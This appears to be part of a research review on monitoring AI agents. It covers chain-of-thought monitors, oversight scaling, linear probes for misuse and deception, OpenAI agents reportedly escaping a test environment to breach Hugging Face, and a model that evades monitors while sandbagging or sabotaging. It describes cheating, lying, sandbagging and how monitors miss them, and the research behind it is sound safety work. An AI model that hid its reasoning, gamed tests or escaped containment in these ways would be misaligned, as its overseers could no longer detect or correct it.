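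A monitor's performance depends a good deal on its prompt. When Jia and colleagues asked the weak DeepSeek monitor to predict the agent's next tool call before giving its verdict, its shortfall in the banking tasks fell from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a similar effect in a test where a 20-line program could always give the right answer. Seven language models averaged 59%, not far above chance, but rose to 84% once they were told what to compare. In a larger group of nine models, the more capable ones did no better, although nine is too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

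*Back to Basics* (2026) gave six weak monitors hints from a formal analysis that flags suspicious actions. The hints raised the weakest monitors' hit rates by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarm rate was held at 5%, so the gain did not come from the monitors becoming more suspicious of every flagged action. Even so, one of the best performers, Qwen3.6-Flash, caught only 52% of the dangerous cases.

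These results suggest that weak monitors often fail because they don't know which detail matters, and that a developer can partly fix this by telling them. A monitor that has been told what to look for is more like a moth's ear, which evolution has tuned to the relevant sound. But this approach has the same weakness as Kezendirane's fixed rules, because a developer can only point to details that someone has thought of.

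No instruction to a monitor helps if the agent's reasoning leaves out the relevant fact. In one of the banking runs, the planted instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through, the agent's reasoning contained no mention of the password or the planted text, and its only conclusion was that the user's message was unclear. The agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations. Every monitor that read the reasoning rated the danger near zero.

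*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) suggests that such gaps can be common. It compared cases where an explicit nudge changed a model's behaviour with cases where the nudge was only implied. Five monitor set-ups, some using GPT-5, read the model's reasoning. Together they caught 88% and 62% of the explicit influences in two settings, but only 27% and 21% of the implicit ones, counting a case as caught if any of the five flagged it. Since several monitors and prompts failed in the same way, the cause is more likely to be evidence missing from the reasoning than poor reading by the monitors.

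Watching the agent's actions avoids this problem but leaves less time to respond. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 identified harmful tool calls almost perfectly once the agent had issued them, but by then the only option left was to block the call. To get an earlier warning, a developer can pause the agent, simulate several ways it might continue and check the tool calls in each. With GPT-5 as the judge, this came within 0.04 of the benchmark. GPT-4o did much worse because it couldn't tell planted actions from ones the user had requested, but it came within 0.06 when it was told what the planted instruction was. Each check requires several extra runs of the agent and a safe copy of its environment to run them in.

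### What happens as the gap grows

None of these studies varied the capability gap between monitor and agent over a wide range. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did, using four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent. In the first, the opponent hides malicious behaviour in a program and the guard inspects the code. In the second, the guard judges a debate between two models. The third is Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them. In the fourth, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company.

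They rated each model's skill on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A guard 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. But these ratings measure skill at one game, which may not increase at the same rate as general ability. In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over them. In the code game, opponents gained more from general ability than guards did, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden flaw that worked, though their flaws were no harder to spot.

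Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of monitors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted monitor for the next. Every step has to succeed, so smaller steps are individually safer, but each added step is another chance to fail. In an invented example, skill rises one point for each point of general ability, the rules give the monitor a 300-point advantage, and the agent is 400 points more capable. A single step succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 64% of the time each, or 41% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 76% of the time each, but only 33% together.

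Engels and colleagues estimated the guards' chance of success at a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game, as 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for the hidden code and 9% for the escape. The rates fell further for stronger agents. These figures don't predict hit rates for chain-of-thought monitors, because the guards were playing games rather than reading an opponent's private reasoning. But they do show that the same gap can matter much more in one task than in another, so a developer might do better to change the monitor's task than to look for a slightly stronger monitor.

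### Training a model to be easier to read

Developers can also train the model to write more informative reasoning instead of changing the monitor. Earlier attempts rewarded the model whenever a monitor predicted its behaviour correctly, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Anwar and colleagues trained without a monitor, rewarding reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict.

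For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain *i* and its output *o*ᵢ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length. Suppose that an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the term in brackets is log 3, or about 1.1. If the output were equally likely after all four, the term would be zero, because reading the reasoning would reveal nothing that the prompt didn't. Training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which makes it costly to develop a private code.

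Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on three sets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1-nano, a small monitor, then read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe cases, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one set, 64.1% to 67.4% on another and 61.3% to 66.1% on the third. The monitor was still poor, since guessing would give 50%.

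The method also recovered information lost when developers train models to reason more briefly, which they sometimes do because long reasoning is expensive. On a set of science questions, it restored 56% of the monitorability that a larger model had lost through this training, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24%.

In a third experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a small coding model that cheated on 86% of its tasks and whose reasoning rarely revealed the cheating. They trained it further with and without the penalty.

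| Coding model | Tasks it cheated on | Monitor's hit rate | Monitor's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After training without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The model trained without the penalty is easier to monitor as measured by g-mean² (0.44 compared with 0.36), but its false alarm rate is about five times as high. If cheating were rare and equally common in both models, an alarm about the model trained with the penalty would be roughly three and a half times as likely to be correct. The model trained with the penalty also solved 49% of tasks honestly, compared with 21% for the other model.

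The hit rates cover only the cheating that remained, so the two models' figures describe different sets of cases. The training changed what the models did as well as what they revealed, which is welcome here but makes the effect on monitorability harder to isolate. Researchers had also prepared all of these models for the purpose or trained them on a narrow set of tasks. Anwar and colleagues say future work should test whether the gains last through further training and carry over to stronger agents whose reasoning is naturally uninformative.

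### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes some of the agents' reasoning, which was often explicit. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised.

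OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on much of its other work, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, an alert about unusual use of login credentials led to their discovery on 19 July, more than a week after the breach began.

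The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but it concerns a monitor applied in hindsight to a known incident. When OpenAI reviewed the agents' records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's hit rate on this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefits from the same work, it has been told what to look for, which also helped the weak monitors above.

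The incident also doesn't show how much a monitor would have gained from reading the reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes another safeguard, in which a model reviews any tool call that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments, this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions of them. If a company checked a million harmless runs a day with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, its staff would receive 100 false alarms a day. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Investigating 100 such alerts could take up to 50 hours of work a day.

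An early warning also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed after the affected system was repaired.

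## Linear probes that read a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can't help if the agent acts without writing down what it is about to do. But a developer who runs the agent can look at the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to flag one property of the text or of the model's behaviour.

### How a probe works

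A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, and each layer changes the list. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

Let **a** be the list from one layer at one token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

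$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$$

The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. To find the weights **w** and the constant *b*, researchers record the language model's activations on examples labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust them, without changing the model itself, until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, the weights were (2, −1, 0.5), *b* was −1 and the threshold was 1. Activations of (1.5, 0.5, 2) would score 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5 and set off the alarm. Activations of (0.5, 1, 2) would score 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low to set it off.

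A probe is about as simple as the locust's collision detector, but it reads the agent's internal activity, which no prey can do with a predator.

A probe adds little computation because the agent computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 numbers in each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model reading the same text would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. However, only someone with access to the agent's activations can use a probe, and each new agent generally needs its own.

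### Detecting misuse by people

AI companies already use probes to detect people who are trying to misuse a model. Misuse is easier to detect than deception by the model, because the dangerous request or answer is in the text, where experts can read and label it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, its main language model, are based partly on this work. The error rates below come from test prompts, not live use.

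| Test prompts | Plain linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

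The plain probe missed almost every long attack because it averages its score over all the tokens. If a 100-token request scores 10 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1, the average is still about −1. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short dangerous passage can still produce a high score. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear, but running it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model.

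Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the miss rate. This can still fit Nesse's smoke detector principle because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, this weighting would treat each miss as about 1,000 times as bad as each false alarm.

The probe can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which then reads fewer than 10% of the prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

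Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons works in a similar way. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during each exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from a smaller model. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false alarm rate would be about 0.05%.

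The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The trial couldn't measure the system's hit rate because nobody knew how many real attacks it missed. But testers trying to evade it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why they work well together.

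### A probe for strategic deception

Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. FAR.AI, a research organisation that develops probes, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a model that deceives people only when it can get away with it probably has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. If so, its activations could be an index of deception.

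Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that there may be no single internal sign of deception to find. A chess program can often play a particular kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because its search produces the moves. Evidence is mixed on whether training pressure leads models to mask their activations. FAR.AI reports that ordinary reinforcement learning led to surprisingly little masking, although some earlier work suggested otherwise.

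The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute and describe how it works in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data pair simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut the last five words from each statement and train the probe on the activations at the last five tokens of what remains. They then set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests.

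Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on more elaborate lies. In one test, a model playing a trading bot receives an inside tip and, if it trades on the tip, must explain the trade to its boss. Other tests covered role-play and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The team reported a hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the hit rate to 73.2%. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7% of the corrected probe's alarms would be right.

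### Few examples are clearly deceptive

Researchers can measure a hit rate only if they know which cases are dangerous. Smith and colleagues argue that there are few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. (Bilal Chughtai also worked on the Goldowsky-Dill probe.)

Strategic deception can be hard to tell from reflex. A stick insect fools predators with its shape, and an opossum plays dead when threatened, but neither needs any idea of what the predator believes, as a bluffing poker player does of an opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum than the poker player, so a good detector of strategic deception might not flag it.

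Many tests also ask the model to play a part. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself standing stiffly upright and then lied. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been acting out the role without trying to deceive anyone.

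Prompts can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed this, it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

Mislabelled test examples can make a good detector look worse than a bad one. Suppose 40 of the 100 "lies" in a test are really role-play. A perfect deception detector would flag only the other 60 and appear to miss 40%, while a probe that flagged every untrue sentence, including fiction, would flag all 100 and appear perfect.

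Researchers can avoid judging intent by looking for statements the model knows are false, but they still have to establish what it knows. They can look for evidence in its chain of thought, but the test then leaves out lies that the model never writes about there, where a probe would be most useful.

Cooney and colleagues accepted this limitation. They trained 13 models to hide something and deny it, then kept only the responses in which the reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. One model had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her words into French, but said it didn't know her gender. The researchers also examined seven earlier families of models trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of those models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

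### New kinds of lie

Probes often fail on lies that differ from those in their training data, much as prey can fail to recognise a new predator. The rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, on the 13 trained models.

The threshold caused part of this drop. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, doesn't depend on the threshold. It fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separated the two.

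*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data sometimes lowered the score on new kinds. One likely reason is that a probe trained on lies the model was instructed to tell partly detects the instruction.

Some probes do worse than guessing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a linear probe on four kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter model.

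| Kind of lie | AUROC | Hit rate at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| Giving wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies. Reversing the probe's weights would raise this AUROC to 0.87 but lower the AUROC for false identities to 0.16. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using the model's response to a follow-up question, scored between 0.82 and 1.00, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect the lies. The difficulty is finding one set of weights that works for all four kinds.

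A probe can score well overall and still miss the lies that matter most. The probe in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the model told only 122 of the 2,928 lies in the test without being instructed to, and the probe flagged only 2% of those. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies. These lies were subtle, so missing them isn't strong evidence that the probe was broken, but a model that deceives people on its own initiative might well choose subtle lies.

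A probe may transfer better if it ignores details specific to its training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had a language model pick out activation patterns that seemed related to deception in general, and trained a probe on those alone. On a version of the insider trading test, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test setting itself, but it closed only 25% for sandbagging.

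### More varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to improve transfer with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model should have known was false. The researchers tested their probes on agents that had been told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's request. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probes' scores for "yes" and "no" replies.

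On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. So the comparison doesn't show that probes beat monitors that read the agent's reasoning. The researchers set every threshold on the test data, which probably inflates the results for all the detectors. The best probe wasn't linear, although a group of linear probes did nearly as well on most of the larger agents.

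These probes kept improving with more data, whereas Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing kinds of lie never gave the best result. But they drew only 1,000 examples from their mixed collection, which may have been too few for variety to help.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could distinguish a lie from an identical true statement. They used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. When two models deny having the same goal, one may be lying and the other telling the truth, so the text alone can't show which is lying. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models. The simpler method of asking each model whether it had answered truthfully, and measuring how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no", did about as well.

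The eighth model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company but behave normally with users on the free tier. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of its false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag them, but a developer who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the hidden goal.

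## GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less

Developers would need probes less if reasoning models always wrote down what they were about to do. In early 2026 there was some reason for optimism, because models could barely control what they wrote in their chains of thought. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which controls its chain of thought much better and reveals less in it.

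### A test that models failed in March

In March 2026 OpenAI published CoT-Control, which tests controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the test's more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

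The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Scores rose slightly when OpenAI told the models that a monitor was watching. In two families of models, larger ones had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics.

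OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. The test is also only an indirect measure of the ability that matters, because a model that can't keep to lower case for a thousand words might still leave out one incriminating fact.

### Higher control in September

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives results for three of the benchmarks in CoT-Control. Because long chains of thought are harder to control, OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra led on all three benchmarks and all eight kinds of instruction. These figures aren't comparable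 with the March scores, which cover more benchmarks and don't hold length fixed.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test, in which Astra followed the instruction 93% of the time and Sol 48%. Astra's score was about twice Sol's in this test, but nearly four times Sol's in the other.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to answer a history question while thinking about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The two older models kept discussing the question. To do this, Astra had to both write unrelated text and find the answer without working it out in words.

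### Monitoring in ordinary conditions

A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. To measure how much Astra's reasoning normally reveals, OpenAI used the suite of tests that Guan and colleagues built, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI did nothing in these tests to encourage Astra to evade the monitor.

The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning when it read only the chain of thought, and generally did worse when it read both the reasoning and the actions. Most of the drop in the reasoning-only results came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed.

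In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that mentioned the patient's opinion. In both, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote down seemed unrelated to the change.

In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording makes the monitor's job harder whether or not it is deliberate.

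A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but this makes up for little of the loss. The improvement was real in two tests, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In a third, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well. (That test assigns the agent a harmful side task, so "ordinary" here can include instructions to misbehave.) In two more, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

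### When OpenAI told the model to avoid detection

OpenAI's other tests measured how well Astra can escape notice when someone wants it to. Depending on the test, it had to attack a decoy server or deliberately underperform on tests of knowledge or coding. The table shows how often monitors caught it when it succeeded at the task.

| Task, and what OpenAI told Astra about monitoring | Reasoning only | Full record |
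|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy, nothing about a monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Attack a decoy, a monitor reads the reasoning | much lower | 100% |
| Sandbag on dangerous-knowledge questions, avoid detection | under 11% | close to 0% |
| Sandbag on coding tasks, avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

The reasoning-only monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions, even when Sol had the same instruction to avoid detection.

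The difference between attacks and sandbagging probably arises because an attack on a server is visible in the agent's actions, whatever the agent writes. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so the chain of thought may be the only place where the intention shows. The full-record monitor in the sandbagging tests was also the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which wasn't built specifically to find sandbagging. On the dangerous-knowledge questions, it missed nearly all the sandbagging by both models, even when neither was trying to hide it.

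OpenAI also had Astra carry out sabotage alongside real coding work, in a copy of some of OpenAI's systems. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the reasoning, particularly when Astra had step-by-step guidance and reasoned little. A monitor designed for these tasks missed almost nothing when it could read the full record. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

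Astra seems unable to hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it math problems that take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while doing other work. A monitor with the full record always noticed. Astra might succeed under different instructions, but the result suggests that its chain of thought is still an index for harmful tasks that require a lot of written reasoning. When a task requires little or none, Astra can leave the reasoning out without doing worse.

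OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evasion findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. The second row of the table is a partial exception. OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide. Astra still wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest effort setting. Mentioning the monitor had no such effect on the dangerous-knowledge questions.

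### Half as many serious flags

Astra's reasoning became less informative, but its measured behaviour improved. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated each turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking.

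Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither received any at level 4. Milder flags appeared on 13.62% of Astra's tasks, compared with 19.46% of Sol's, although Astra received more flags for searching for login credentials.

OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this comparison from the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If both models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor's hit rate would have had to fall by 53% to produce these numbers. A fall that large seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, especially since the full-record monitors above still caught nearly all the conspicuous sabotage, but it can't be ruled out for concealed misbehaviour. Part of the improvement could therefore be a fall in detection, and the simulation can't show how much.

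Astra also does better on tests that score actions, which avoid this problem. In one, agents could find a message board containing unauthorised instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a research task in which they could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In the Codex simulation, it mentioned that it might be being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that writes less could suspect a test without saying so. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting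 and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

The UK AI Security Institute also ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. In a group of runs chosen because this behaviour was likely, Astra's reasoning always discussed what was in scope, so a monitor had something to read.

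### Less need to write, or more control?

OpenAI says it is still investigating the causes. The simplest explanation for the results in ordinary conditions is that Astra can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same chance on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

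Greater control over the text better explains the results under instructions to hide. The two explanations may be closely linked, because a model that doesn't depend on its chain of thought to find the answer is free to write anything there. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with what Astra could do without reasoning. The hidden mathematics problems also fit this account, since Astra's ability to hide broke down when the task required it to write.

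The timing of the rise is harder to explain. Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the controllability of the small model in the March study collapsed. Two other possible causes of the rise are a change in Astra's design and training pressure on its reasoning.

#### Recurrent depth

An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can compute more per token. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and each layer can do at most one step per run. A model with 100 layers must write at least ten tokens to finish. If it runs all its layers four times per token, it needs only three, which leaves a monitor much less to read.

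Davies and Bearman note that press reports attributed a recurrent-depth design to Astra and that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed them. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the change in controllability. Its finding that controllability rose during training supports this, since a model's design normally stays the same throughout training. But recurrent depth would most directly affect how much a model can do without writing. If that ability makes the text easier to control, the design could still have contributed by making the rise possible.

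Outsiders can't settle this without details of the model's design. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report a model's "opaque serial depth" and let outsiders verify it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

#### Accidental grading

Developers worry most about training that rewards or penalises the chain of thought directly. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant pressure of this kind. But earlier in 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally let the models that scored attempts during reinforcement learning read the reasoning of some of the models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this when it built a system to scan past training for the problem.

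Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake probably did no substantial damage. OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the trained models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

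Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still thought OpenAI's measures could miss a rare but important change. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader lowered its score each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

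In a small experiment at Google, this kind of pressure had a large effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, and was not part of any released model, the share of cheating that the model did silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. Baker and colleagues had seen much the same when they trained an agent against a monitor.

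Neither result shows that such pressure affected Astra. The pressure could also have been indirect. Redwood's reviewer points out that rewarding certain kinds of answer can also change the reasoning, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit of omitting things. Astra's short chains of thought would also fit training that rewarded brief reasoning, but this is a guess.

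### What Anthropic and Google reported

Anthropic has had a similar accident. According to Redwood Research, graders could see the models' reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a milder change than OpenAI did. On tests modelled on CoT-Control, Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that the model is harder to monitor.

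Anthropic also tested how often Mythos 5.1, when instructed to, could finish a harmful side task without being noticed by a monitor, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic searched for the instructions that worked best for each model it tested. In one set of tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16 to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% when it couldn't. In another set, with the reasoning visible, it succeeded in 13% of attempts with extended reasoning on and 22% with it off, the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released.

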